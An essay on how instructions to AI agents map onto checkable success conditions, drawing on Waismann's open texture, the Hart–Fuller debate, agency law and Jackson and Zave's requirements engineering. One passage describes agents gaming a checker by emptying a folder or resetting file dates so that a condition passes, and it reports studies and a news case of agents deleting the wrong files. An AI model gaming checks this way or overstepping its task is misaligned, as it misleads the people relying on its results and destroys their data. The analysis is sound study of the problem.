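# Open texture in everyday instructions and the limits of formal task goals

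## What it means to turn an instruction into a checkable condition

A software agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, for example by moving files, running commands or sending messages. For most of the history of computing, people told such programs what to do in a formal language, but agents built on language models take their tasks in ordinary sentences. A program can confirm success only by evaluating a checkable condition, a statement that is true or false of data the program can read. An instruction in English is not such a statement, so somebody has to turn it into one, and it is an open question how much of the speaker's intent the condition captures. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and notes that it troubled software engineers long before AI wrote code.

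### A condition for a shared folder

Suppose someone on a small team tells an agent, "Tidy the shared project folder and delete what we no longer need." To check the result automatically, a programmer might start with the condition that no file older than 90 days remains in the folder. The checker, a few lines of code that evaluate this condition, reads each file's modification date and returns "fail" if any file is over the limit and "pass" otherwise.

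The person who gave the instruction also has a standard, their intent, which is whatever they would accept as the task done, including anything they did not think to mention. One of the files is a contract that the team signed two years ago and is still bound by. If the agent deletes it along with everything else of that age, the checker returns "pass" even though the team has lost a document it needs. This is a false pass, in which the checker accepts a result that does not meet the intent. If the agent keeps the contract, the checker returns "fail" on a result the team would have been happy with, which is a false fail. Every acceptable result for this folder keeps the contract, so the checker fails all of them.

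An obvious repair is to exempt every file listed in the team's register of live contracts. This removes the false fail, since an agent can now keep the contract and still pass. The false pass remains, because a folder from which the contract has been deleted also contains no old, unregistered files. To remove it, the programmer needs a second clause requiring every registered file to still be in the folder. With both clauses, the condition handles this contract correctly as long as somebody keeps the register up to date. But it still rejects a folder containing a three-year-old logo that the designer opens every month, and it still accepts one containing forty duplicate spreadsheets from last week.

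A more thorough repair lists both the objects that the agent should change and everything it must leave untouched. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built checkers this way for 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting stale branches from a code repository. Each checker compares the state of the system before and after the run against both lists. This works because the researchers constructed every task and knew the safe outcome in advance. For the project folder, someone would have to go through the files one by one and mark which should go, which is most of the work of tidying it.

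Lahiri describes the same two errors in terms borrowed from program verification. A specification is sound if it does not reject correct behaviour, so an unsound one yields false fails. It is complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour, so an incomplete one yields false passes. His example of the second is a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the elements two lists have in common. Everything in the result had to appear in both lists, and nothing could appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". An automated test then showed that the empty list always satisfies it. (An empty folder satisfies the 90-day condition in just the same way.)

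Lawyers and psychologists have older terms for part of this, the letter and the spirit of a rule. The letter is what the words literally require, and the spirit is the purpose they serve. An agent that moves every loose file into one subfolder named "misc" has arguably followed the letter of an instruction to tidy the folder, but not its spirit, because nobody can find anything afterwards. A checkable condition may depart from the letter as well, for example by adding a figure of 90 days that appears nowhere in the instruction.

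### Four ways the sentence leaves the result open

Some of the trouble in the folder comes from the programmer's choice of condition, but much of it was already in the sentence, in more than one form, and these forms need different remedies. In everyday speech, people tend to call them all ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "Jane's sister will come to visit", which people sometimes call ambiguous when Jane has several sisters, and notes that theorists in many fields find it useful to distinguish ambiguity from underspecification, vagueness and context sensitivity.

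An instruction is ambiguous, in the narrower sense, when its words have two or more distinct readings. "Delete" might mean moving a file to the bin, where it can be recovered, or erasing it. "We" might mean the speaker's team or everybody with access to the folder. Lahiri gives a programming example, "remove duplicates" from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. One reading keeps a single copy of each number and gives [1, 2, 3, 4], and the other drops every number that occurs more than once and gives [1, 3, 4]. A condition can express either reading exactly, so one question to the user is enough to settle which is meant, but agents do not reliably ask it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five cases with verbs such as "finalize", which could mean saving a document or sending it, and no model pointed out the ambiguity in any of them. Some results were harmless only because the model happened to pick the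 less risky reading. Five cases can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a good outcome is weak evidence that an agent understood the instruction.

Kennedy stresses in *Ambiguity and vagueness* that vagueness is a different kind of uncertainty, because the doubt is about what a particular term means rather than which of two readings is intended. A vague term has borderline cases. "No longer need" has one meaning, but it is unclear whether it covers minutes that someone consults perhaps once a year. The usual remedy is to stipulate a line. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) give the example of "tall", which speakers could agree to apply to any man of at least 1.835 metres. The 90-day limit is the same sort of stipulation. It makes the condition computable, but it treats a file of 89 days and a file of 91 days differently, which nobody on the team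 would do.

An instruction is underspecified when it leaves out something the speaker cares about or the task depends on. The instruction here leaves open whether a backup exists, whether subfolders count, and whether the agent may touch files that belong to another department. The agent can't work these out from the words, so it has to ask or look. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long agent tasks with information removed, classifies the gaps by running agents on the tasks. A gap is critical to the outcome if agents consistently fail without the missing information, while other gaps turn out to be benign. *LHAW* uses "underspecified" only for requests that cannot succeed without the missing information. Ji and colleagues use it whenever the operation, the object or its scope is unstated, including when a phrase like "the old one" fits several objects. This is the same problem as in the example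 of Jane's sisters, where the word has one meaning but the hearer lacks the information to tell which sister is meant.

Open texture is the hardest of the four to deal with. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in 1945, and H. L. A. Hart later took it into the philosophy of law. Shapiro and Roberts define a term as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the term nor any other fact determines whether the term applies. Their clearest example, taken from a dictionary of philosophy, is "mother". The word caused no difficulty until medicine made it possible for one woman to produce the ovum, another to carry the child and a third to raise it. Speakers had assumed that the three roles go together, and their past usage didn't determine how to apply the word when different women filled them.

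The same problem can arise with the folder. Suppose the team carefully defines a file as needed if it is in the contract register or if a team member has opened it in the past year. It then installs a search assistant that reads every file overnight and answers questions from what it has read. Nobody opens the old minutes any more, yet the team relies on them daily, and it is unclear whether a team member has "opened" them. The team had assumed that people who use a file also open it. It can now decide the case and amend the wording, but it could not have done so beforehand because it did not know where the gap was. Shapiro and Roberts quote Waismann on the contrast: "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot."

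Philosophers still disagree about how sharp that contrast is. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for treating open texture as merely the possibility of vagueness, while Shapiro and Roberts see no need to decide whether open texture is a kind of vagueness or vagueness a kind of open texture. In practice, someone writing a checker can draw a line through the doubtful cases of a vague term because they are already known, but can't do this for open texture because the doubtful cases have not turned up yet.

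### Where the condition used to come from

Earlier agents did not face the problem in this form, because their designers gave them the goal as a condition. The classic case is STRIPS, a planning program for robots that Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described in *STRIPS* while it was still under construction. It represented the world as a set of logical statements and the goal as another formula, then searched for a sequence of actions leading to a state in which a theorem prover could derive the goal. The task "push a box to place b" became ∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)), which means that some box is at b. This made success checkable, but the formula leaves out the pushing, so a box that stood at b from the start satisfies it. A person made that translation and judged it good enough, and the program received only the formula.

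Later work on agent programming refined the idea. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues distinguish a "goal-to-be", which describes a state, from a "goal-to-do", which is a plan or sequence of actions, and object that the practical languages of the time had only the second. Their own language, GOAL, lets an agent hold a goal only while it does not believe the goal has been achieved. In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues write a goal as Goal(s, P, f), meaning that the agent should achieve condition s using the plans P, and give up if condition f becomes true. Execution continues until s or f holds.

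Their example is a hungry cat that plans a route on to a table where there is food. If somebody moves the food, the cat can carry out its plan perfectly and still not reach its goal. An agent needs to store s as well as the plan to detect this. The check has two limitations, which apply to any checker. The agent tests s against its beliefs, so a mistaken belief can make it stop too early. And if s already holds at the start, the goal counts as achieved without the agent doing anything, as would happen with the 90-day condition in a folder full of recent junk.

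Ji and colleagues describe how current coding agents work. The language model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to another service, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the turn ends. Nothing in that loop represents the state the user wanted unless somebody adds a checker. Ji and colleagues tested five such agent configurations on maintenance instructions of varying clarity, with confirmation prompts switched off. The agents touched a wrong object or exceeded the necessary scope in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which they acted. The researchers deliberately made most of the instructions unclear, so these rates don't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

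People also make such requests outside the laboratory. According to The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, the investor Nick Davidov asked an agent to organise his wife's desktop and approved its request to delete temporary Office files. He said the agent then deleted a folder with fifteen years of family photographs while trying to rename it. This was an error in execution that a better reading of the instruction would not have prevented. But a checker that looked only for leftover temporary files would have passed the result.

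### Two views of the gap

Two recurring positions on turning an instruction into a checkable condition are less opposed than they sound. I(w) denotes whether the person would accept a result w, and C(w) denotes whether the checker passes it.

The first view is that every finite condition disagrees with the instruction's intent in some possible situation. The reason, as Margalit summarises Waismann in *Open Texture*, is that no set of rules can fix how an empirical term applies in all possible situations, because we cannot envisage them all. Refuting this view for a given instruction would take a condition and an argument that it matches the intent in every possible situation. A long record of correct verdicts is not enough, since it covers only situations that have occurred.

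This seems achievable for instructions about purely mathematical objects, though it is easier to get wrong than one would expect. Lahiri offers a two-part condition for the second reading of "remove duplicates": every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. The result [1, 1, 3, 4] can satisfy both parts even though it repeats 1. Adding a clause that no number occurs more than once in the result rules out such repeats for every possible list. No comparable clause is available for "what we no longer need". So the first view is most plausible for instructions with empirical terms, which include nearly everything people ask an agent to do in an office.

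The second view is that for most practical tasks there is some C that agrees with I closely enough on the results that actually arise. This is a claim about frequencies, which one can measure by collecting results, having the people who set the tasks judge them, and counting the false passes and false fails. This requires first deciding which tasks to sample and how much error to tolerate. The two errors need separate limits, because a false fail on the project folder takes a colleague a few minutes to check, while a false pass may lose the contract. How far anyone can trust a "pass" also depends on how often the agent gets the task wrong.

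Both views can be true of the same instruction. Shapiro and Roberts say roughly this about technical and legal definitions, which people make precise enough for the purpose at hand, though some open texture may remain. A team might use its amended condition for ten years without coming across a file it fails on.

Agents that search for ways to satisfy C complicate the second view, because the results that arise then depend partly on C itself. A colleague who tidies the folder by hand will make some good decisions and overlook some things. An agent looking for any way to ensure that "no file older than 90 days remains" could empty the folder, move the old files to another folder, pack them into a single archive dated today, or reset every modification date with one command, and the checker would pass all four results. Lahiri touches on the same difficulty when he proposes to measure completeness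 by altering correct outputs and counting how many alterations a specification catches, since this measure is informative only if the alterations resemble mistakes that people and AI systems really make. A condition that wrongly passes one result in a thousand when people do the tidying may do so far more often for an agent whose training rewarded it for passing.

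## The philosophical argument that no definition covers every case

The claim that every finite condition departs from the intent in some possible situation rests on an argument about ordinary words such as "cat" and "gold". Waismann made it in "Verifiability", the 1945 essay in which he introduced open texture. He was arguing against the theory of meaning of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists in interwar Vienna to which he had belonged. Moritz Schlick, who led the Circle, held that the meaning of a sentence is the method of verifying it (Thornton 2023, *Closing In on Open Texture*). If Schlick was right, anyone who understood the sentence "the folder is tidy" would already have a test for tidiness, and a programmer would only need to write it down.

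### The cat next door

Waismann asks how he could verify that there is a cat next door. Suppose he goes in, sees the animal, strokes it and hears it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or it dies and somebody revives it. He could say that it was a cat with extraordinary properties or that it belonged to a new species, and past use of the word "cat" doesn't favour either answer.

In *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, Ogleznev (2022) presents Waismann as reasoning that we cannot conclusively verify an empirical sentence because we cannot exhaustively define its terms, and that we cannot define them exhaustively because we cannot exhaustively describe the things they refer to.

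Someone can always add another detail to a description of a physical thing, however long the description is. A definition mentions only some of the details, usually those that distinguish the thing from others people might confuse it with. So there could be a thing that has every feature in the definition but also has a feature nobody considered, which leaves competent speakers unsure what to call it. The definition does not settle that case, so checking that a thing satisfies every clause does not conclusively verify that the word applies.

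Waismann applies the argument to "gold", a word that seems precisely defined because gold can be identified by the characteristic lines in its spectrum. He imagines a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for it, but emits a new sort of radiation. He grants that such things do not happen, but his argument requires only that they could. We have defined gold only well enough to distinguish it from alloys and other metals, because that is all we have needed so far.

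A definition can settle cases that nobody foresaw, so the argument needs more than the fact that some cases are unforeseen. The condition "no file is larger than one gigabyte" covers file formats that nobody has invented yet, whatever they contain. Part of what the argument needs is the point that "mother" illustrated, that speakers rely on assumptions and the gap in a definition shows when one of these fails. Here the assumptions are that cats do not swell to the size of a house or come back from the dead. Shapiro and Roberts do not claim that every case works this way, but the pattern suggests that gaps are more likely in a word that combines several features which have always gone together than in a word for a single measured quantity.

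The idea comes partly from Ludwig Wittgenstein, with whom Waismann worked for years. According to *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Waismann had access to drafts of the *Philosophical Investigations*, and one of his key examples is closely based on Wittgenstein's work. In section 80 of that book, Wittgenstein imagines going to fetch a chair that suddenly disappears, returns a few moments later so that he can touch it, and then seems to disappear again. He asks whether we already have rules for whether the word "chair" can apply to such a thing. Waismann describes a similar case, in which a friend vanishes as one goes up to shake his hand.

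Waismann and Wittgenstein draw different lessons from the missing rules. Waismann uses their absence against Schlick's theory. Wittgenstein asks whether we miss the rules when we use the word "chair", and whether their absence means that we attach no meaning to it. His answer to both is evidently no. People successfully fetch chairs without a rule for chairs that vanish. This is much the same idea as the view that most practical tasks can be formalized well enough.

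### No vehicles in the park

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, discusses the problem in law, using the example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart calls the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He argues that there must be a core, because people could not communicate or regulate anything with general words unless those words had some standard instance. There will also be a penumbra, because nature and human invention keep producing things that share some features with the standard instance and lack others. Whoever applies the rule to such a thing has to make a decision that logic and the facts do not settle. On Hart's account, a judge who decides such cases well relies on some idea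 of what the law ought to be.

Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks the example almost certainly comes from a 1931 Supreme Court case about whether an aeroplane was a vehicle under a law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines.

Hart adopted Waismann's term in *The Concept of Law* (1961) and gave two reasons why legislators cannot avoid the problem. The first is their relative ignorance of fact, since they do not know all the combinations of circumstances that the future may bring. The second is a relative indeterminacy of aim. The people who banned vehicles wanted peace and quiet, and they had cars and buses in mind. They had not decided whether to give up some of that quiet for children in electric toy cars, because the question had not occurred to them. When it does come up, somebody has to weigh the quiet against the children's pleasure, and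 doing so makes the original aim more definite.

Indeterminacy of aim is a harder problem for a checker than any that Waismann raises. A condition C can match the intent I on the toy car only if the person has a settled view about toy cars, or would have one on reflection. If they do not, C has nothing to match yet, and a programmer who picks a value for that case is making the decision for them.

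Scholars dispute how closely Hart's idea resembles Waismann's. In *H. L. A. Hart and the “open texture” of language* (1991), quoted by Ogleznev, Bix notes that Waismann was writing about language in general, while Hart was writing about how people apply and interpret rules. Thornton goes further and argues that Hart and Waismann describe different phenomena, and that Hart's is much closer to ordinary vagueness in the law. He blames part of the confusion on the translation. Waismann's German phrase was *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. The English "open texture" leaves out the word "concepts", which made it easy to speak of the open texture of rules or of law itself.

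The examples partly support Thornton. Bicycles and roller skates were familiar in 1958, so the doubt about them is vagueness, which a drafter could have removed by listing them. But Hart's penumbra also contains the Segways and hoverboards that Ogleznev adds to the doubtful cases. Nobody could have listed those in 1958, and they come closer to what Waismann had in mind.

The larger difference is that Waismann asks whether anything determines that a word applies, while Hart asks who may decide when nothing does, and on what grounds. A speaker who meets the gigantic cat can say that he doesn't know what to call it, but a court has to rule for one side. Schauer, in *Friedrich Waismann and the Distinctive Logic of Legal Language*, makes this predicament central to legal decisions, because the legal system regularly faces open texture and has to give an answer anyway. A checker that can return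 only "pass" or "fail" also has to give a verdict in doubtful cases. A programmer could add a third verdict, "refer to a person", but it would help only in the doubtful cases that the program can recognise.

Hart also thought that rules are by nature defeasible, meaning that they are open to exceptions nobody can list in advance. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, replies that defeasibility is a contingent feature of certain rules in certain legal systems. A legal system can treat some of its rules as having no unstated exceptions and accept the results. Someone giving instructions has the same choice. "Never touch the production database" may be meant literally, even when touching it would help.

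### A truck on a pedestal and a passenger asleep

Lon Fuller of Harvard replied to Hart in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review* and attacked the core, which Hart probably thought was the least controversial part. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, argues that a car is an easy case only because we can see roughly what the rule is for. We know without stopping to think that a noisy car has to stay out, whether the aim is to keep the park quiet or to protect people strolling in it. He then supposes that some local patriots want to put a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other citizens think it would be an eyesore and cite the rule against vehicles. Fuller asks whether the truck falls in the core or the penumbra.

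Fuller's other case concerns a statute that makes sleeping in any railway station an offence, punishable by a five-dollar fine. The police arrest two men. One, a passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, was sitting upright and gently snoring. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fines the second man and releases the first has failed in his duty to the law.

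A sensor that detected sleep would wrongly fail the passenger, who is asleep, and wrongly pass the man with the blanket, who is awake. Both men are clear cases, and neither is unforeseen in Waismann's sense. This kind of error does not depend on open texture, and a more careful definition of sleep would not reduce it.

Fuller also makes the stronger claim that nobody can interpret a word in a statute without knowing the statute's aim. He completes the fragment "All improvements must be promptly reported to" in several ways. If the report goes to the head nurse, the improvements are in patients' health, and if it goes to the town planning authority, they are buildings. Fuller uses a third ending, a committee on relations with the parents of primary school children, to answer the objection that this is ordinary ambiguity, which the setting resolves. We can't tell from the educational setting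 alone whether the pupil or the teacher has improved. We work it out by asking what such a rule could be for.

Schauer defends Hart against the stronger claim. He argues that the truck is a good counterexample only because a truck is a vehicle. If the veterans had wanted to plant a bed of poppies as a memorial, nobody would have thought the rule prohibited it. Fuller therefore relies on what he denies, a meaning that words carry by shared convention before anyone asks about purpose. Without such conventions, people could not understand new sentences from strangers. Schauer, an American lawyer, says he understands more of a New Zealand statute on corporate insolvency, a subject he knows nothing about, than of a French provision on free expression, a subject he knows far better.

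He also thinks the sleeping passenger is the better example. One could argue that a truck with no keys, bolted to a base, is no longer a vehicle, but the passenger was physiologically asleep. Real courts have faced conflicts just as plain. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court had to decide whether Elmer Palmer could inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The majority ruled against him, but both the majority and the dissent agreed that the statute on wills, read literally, gave him the property.

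Schauer seems right that we can often tell what the words of a rule require without knowing its purpose, but we can't tell from the words alone whether doing what they require is a good idea, so the case of the sleeping passenger remains unresolved. Fuller suggests reading "sleep" as something like spreading oneself out on a bench or floor to spend the night. This reading handles both of his men correctly, but it also permits a third man to spend every night in the station sitting upright. Considering the rule's purpose therefore improves the condition without making it complete. Researchers have used the vehicles rule in experiments on whether people without legal training favor a rule's words or its purpose when the two conflict.

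### Closing every case by decree

A drafter can try to answer Waismann by leaving no case open, either by listing what counts as a vehicle and excluding everything else, or by counting anything doubtful as a vehicle. Software already works this way, whether it checks an agent's work or applies a benefit rule that a government has turned into code. It returns a verdict on every input it can process, including inputs its author never imagined.

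This does refute one reading of the argument, that some cases must always lack an answer. In *The Concept of Law*, Hart objects that such a policy settles questions before anyone knows what the cases will involve, when people could settle them reasonably only after they arose. Waismann makes a sharper objection in his later essays, which Shapiro and Roberts discuss. He imagines three rods. Side by side, the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first is a little shorter than the third, and repeated comparisons give the same result. Someone may insist that equality of length is transitive by definition, so the first and third rods are equal whatever the comparison shows. Nothing can refute this person, but people can no longer use the rule to predict what will happen when they put the rods together, and Waismann asks what use the rule then has.

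A decreed condition always yields a verdict, which removes doubt about whether the condition holds but not about whether the verdict agrees with the intent. Stipulation therefore leaves the gap between C and I unchanged. It may even make the gap harder to see, because the program gives no sign when it applies a default to a case nobody had considered.

A different reply appeals to science. Many philosophers, following Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, hold that a word like "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the usual samples. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, and on this view further research would decide whether Waismann's radiating metal was gold. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject the theory, but they point out that people classify things for many purposes besides science. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist has reason to group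 them with oranges. Shapiro and Roberts also find it intuitively correct that words for artefacts, such as "chair" and "house", have open texture. The scientific reply doesn't help with a phrase like "files the team no longer needs", because such files have no shared underlying nature for research to discover.

Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries. They think there is an exact height at which a man becomes tall, but that we cannot find out what it is. Shapiro and Roberts avoid defining vagueness as indeterminacy partly because that would beg the question against epistemicists. If the epistemicist view extends to Waismann's cases, there was always a right answer about the gigantic cat, and he was wrong to say that nothing determined it. He may also have been careless here, since *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes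 him for not satisfactorily separating points about meaning from points about knowledge.

Whether vague words have exact but unknowable boundaries, as epistemicism holds, makes little difference to someone writing a checker, because a programmer cannot code a boundary that nobody can locate. The programmer also needs to match what the person will accept, which need not follow the true boundary of any word. If epistemicism is correct, wrongly deleting a doubtful file may be a factual mistake rather than an arbitrary choice, but the person loses the file in both cases.

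From the start, Waismann exempted mathematics from open texture. A triangle can be described completely by giving its three sides, and he held that the concept of a natural number has a closed texture because a definition fixes it fully. Mathematical statements can still be hard to check. His example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Each term is definite, but nobody can establish the conjecture by going through the even numbers, because there are infinitely many. A checker can therefore be unable to evaluate a condition by testing cases even when the condition has no open texture.

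Some institutional terms also seem to escape open texture, because a rule or a record creates the thing they name. The rules of chess determine exactly when a king is in checkmate. A support ticket is closed when the database marks it as closed, and bizarre cases, such as a gigantic or resurrected ticket, are not a serious concern. Schauer adds that technical terms such as "replevin" can have a plain meaning among lawyers even though few other people know them. He also mentions that umpires in American baseball's two leagues long called strikes differently while applying the same written rule. Each league's practice was stable enough for players to know what to expect, but they could not have learned it from the rule book.

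Waismann's argument does not apply to the condition set by an instruction to close ticket 4012, because "closed" is an institutional term without open texture. Fuller's objection still applies in full, since the person who gave the instruction probably wanted the customer's problem solved, and an agent can close the ticket without solving it.

### From statutes to instructions

Statutes apply for decades to people the legislators never met, and a judge cannot ask the legislature what it meant. An instruction to an agent usually has one addressee, expires when the task is done, and comes from someone who can answer questions. An argument about statutes therefore probably does not apply in full to instructions.

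Exact wording matters less in everyday instructions than in law. Citizens need to know in advance what a statute forbids, and many people think courts should leave lawmaking to legislatures, so a judge has reasons to follow the words even when the result is poor. Someone who asks for a tidy folder rarely has such reasons to insist on the exact words. Fuller's approach of interpreting rules by their purpose is controversial for judges, but it is more or less what everyone expects of a competent assistant.

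Wittgenstein gives an example of this too, in a note to the *Philosophical Investigations*. Somebody asks me to teach the children a game. I teach them to gamble with dice, and he says that he did not mean that sort of game. He can be right about what he meant even if the thought of dice had never crossed his mind when he gave the order. Fuller had used the example in an earlier article, and in his reply to Hart he explains that he wanted to show how reflection, discussion and imagined cases can help people clarify their ends as well as choose the means.

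The man who wanted a game for the children can reject dice at once, so asking him recovers an intent he effectively already had. Asking the parks committee about electric toy cars instead creates an intent, because its members have to decide and may disagree. In both cases, an agent that can ask is better off than a judge, provided that it notices there is something to ask about and that somebody revises the checker to fit the answer.

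The short life of an instruction also gives only limited protection against unforeseen cases. A new invention is unlikely to change the meaning of "vehicle" in the hour an agent takes to tidy a folder, but people can be ignorant of present facts as well as future ones. They often delegate a job like this because they do not want to look at every file, so they give the instruction without knowing what is in the folder. The two-year-old contract was already there, and they failed to provide for it because nobody had looked. Standing instructions, such as "archive each invoice once we have paid it", may run for years and so face much the same problem as a statute.

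The law of agency, which governs people (agents) who act on behalf of others (principals), has long dealt with instructions of this kind. The American Law Institute summarises American law on the subject in its *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006). An agent has authority to do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal meant by certain words, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the words mean what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take them to mean in context.

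This makes purpose part of the instruction from the outset, as Fuller wanted. The agent also interprets the instruction at the moment it acts, when it may have seen the contract and the principal has not. But "reasonably" is not a checkable condition. Lawyers would call it a standard rather than a rule, because applying it takes judgement. The test also concerns the agent's conduct more than the outcome, so an agent who misunderstands the principal for good reasons may have acted within its authority and still produced a result the principal rejects. A checker that only compares a folder's final state with a condition cannot distinguish this agent from a careless one.

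*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies agency law to AI systems and treats discretionary authority as one of the main problems they raise. Kolt doubts that conventional remedies such as monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret. If he is right, the law gives a sensible account of how an agent should read an instruction but is less useful for making sure the agent reads it that way.

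### How often the hard cases arise

Shapiro and Roberts come close to saying that everything Waismann claims is right but hardly matters. They distinguish precision from clarity. A term is precise if its application is determinate in every possible situation. It is clear if it is well enough defined in the situations where people actually use it, and if everyone involved can tell how the context fills in whatever the term leaves open. They think very few expressions in natural language are precise, and that arguably only those of rigorously defined mathematics are. Clarity is enough for communication, and speakers can adapt the language when new situations turn up.

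Hart disagreed on similar grounds with the legal realists, American scholars of the 1930s who stressed how little the written rules settle. As Schauer explains, Hart thought that many of them had studied difficult appeal cases and mistaken these for the ordinary working of the law. People seldom go to court when the answer is obvious, so the cases that reach a judge are a biased sample. Karl Llewellyn, himself a realist, recognized this. He said that litigated cases bear the same relation to the mass of disputes as homicidal mania or sleeping sickness bears to normal life.

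Philosophers' examples are an even more extreme selection. Waismann chose the gigantic cat and the radiating gold because they were possible, regardless of whether they were likely. That was enough against Schlick, since a theory that requires conclusive verification fails if a single doubtful case is possible. But an office manager deciding whether to trust a 90-day condition needs to know how often it goes wrong. Waismann's argument applies equally to a condition that goes wrong only in cases as unlikely as a resurrected cat, which is practically perfect, and to one that goes wrong for every old contract, which is useless. Only a count of false passes and false fails on real folders can distinguish the two.

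## The engineering argument that requirements lie outside the machine

Software engineers ran into the same gap when a program met its specification and the customer still did not get what they wanted. Michael Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) distinguishes such failures from ordinary programming errors. The hardware works and the software meets its specification, but somebody misidentified the requirements or reasoned badly about the world around the computer. Jackson, a software consultant in London, developed an account of these failures in the 1990s with Pamela Zave of AT&T Bell Laboratories. In Zave's summary of their view, requirements are only about the environment.

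### The machine and its environment

Jackson and Zave use "machine" for whatever the developers are building, usually a general-purpose computer with a program on it. The environment is the part of the world in which people will observe and judge the machine's effects. A lift controller's environment includes the floors, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. A requirement is a condition that someone wants to bring about in the environment. The building's owner wants the lift to come when a passenger presses the button, and can say so without mentioning the controller.

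The machine can affect the environment only through events and states that the two share. Switching on the lift motor, for example, is an event in both the controller's program and the motor. When a passenger gives up waiting and takes the stairs, the controller cannot respond, because that event belongs to the environment alone. A specification is a condition on the shared events and states, written so that a programmer can implement it without knowing anything more about the world.

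Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, gives the example of a building that only authorised people may enter. A computer at the door cannot detect who has authority, but it can check a password, so the specification is that the door unlocks when someone types a valid password. This meets the requirement only if authorised people remember their passwords and keep them secret. Easterbrook thinks this assumption might be true in an office and quite false in a care home whose residents share their passwords because they can never remember them.

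The statement about passwords is a domain assumption, a claim about how the world behaves regardless of what the machine does. Jackson and Zave use two grammatical terms to distinguish such claims from wishes. Domain assumptions are in the indicative mood, which states what is true, while requirements and specifications are in the optative mood, which expresses what someone wants to be true. The distinction matters because "only authorised people know the password" could be an assumption or a wish, and a developer who mistakes a wish for a fact will not notice that nobody is responsible for making it true.

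The test for a specification is then

W, S ⊢ R

where W stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. (Jackson and Zave write E instead of W.) The formula means that R follows logically from W and S together, with no further knowledge of the world. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, illustrate it with a traffic light. If S is that crossing roads never have a green light at the same time, and R is that crossing traffic does not collide, then R does not follow from S. It follows, roughly, once W includes the assumptions that drivers obey the lights and that their cars work.

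In 2000, Jackson and Zave published a condensed version with Carl and Elsa Gunter, *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications*. It separates the program from the computer that runs it, so a complete argument must show that the two together satisfy S, and that S satisfies R given W. The model also has to rule out any S that contradicts W, because the two would then entail any requirement. For example, a specification under which visitors never touch a turnstile would entail that nobody gets in without paying, but no machine could meet it while visitors keep pushing. Cox, Hall and Rapanotti (2005), in *A roadmap of problem frames research*, regard this as a pathological case that a constructive method will not run into.

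### From "no one enters without paying" to coins and locks

In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) work through the example of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The turnstile already exists, and the job is to write the software that controls it. A visitor pushes the barrier to an intermediate position, then it keeps rotating by itself and gently pushes the visitor into the zoo. When the turnstile is locked, nobody can push the barrier that far.

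They begin with designations, which are informal rules for recognising the things that the formal terms refer to. There are five kinds of event:

- Coin: a visitor inserts a valid coin.
- Push: a visitor pushes the barrier to its intermediate position.
- Enter: a visitor pushes the barrier fully home and so gains entry.
- Lock: the turnstile receives a locking signal.
- Unlock: the turnstile receives an unlocking signal.

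This list defines the scope of the job. Jackson and Zave point out that the requirement might otherwise concern the zoo's profits, in which case the developers could reasonably recommend selling the land. The list also shows that the machine can sense coins and pushes and control locking and unlocking, but receives no signal from the turnstile when somebody enters.

The customer has two requirements. The payment requirement is that the number of entries never exceeds the number of coins. Coins and entries need not alternate, since a teacher may want to pay for a whole class before the children go in. The access requirement is that anyone who has paid can enter. No machine can guarantee this, because the visitor might be stuck behind a slow family or a police cordon, so Jackson and Zave weaken it to require only that the machine not prevent the entry.

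"Entries never exceed coins" is not yet a specification. It mentions entries, which the machine cannot sense, and the machine has no means of making people insert coins. It also covers the future, whereas a program has to decide what to do from what has happened so far. Jackson and Zave close the distance with three domain assumptions about the turnstile:

- Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push.
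- As long as unlocking and locking signals alternate, starting with an unlock, a visitor can push only after an unlock and before the next lock.
- At least 750 milliseconds pass between a push and the entry that follows it, and at least 10 milliseconds between that entry and the next push.

Since pushes and entries alternate, the number of entries is always either equal to the number of pushes or one less. So if the machine can keep pushes from exceeding coins, then

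entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

and the payment requirement holds. This is slightly stricter than what the customer asked for, but the extra strictness is unavoidable. Once a visitor has pushed, nothing can stop the entry, and nothing can force anybody to put in another coin.

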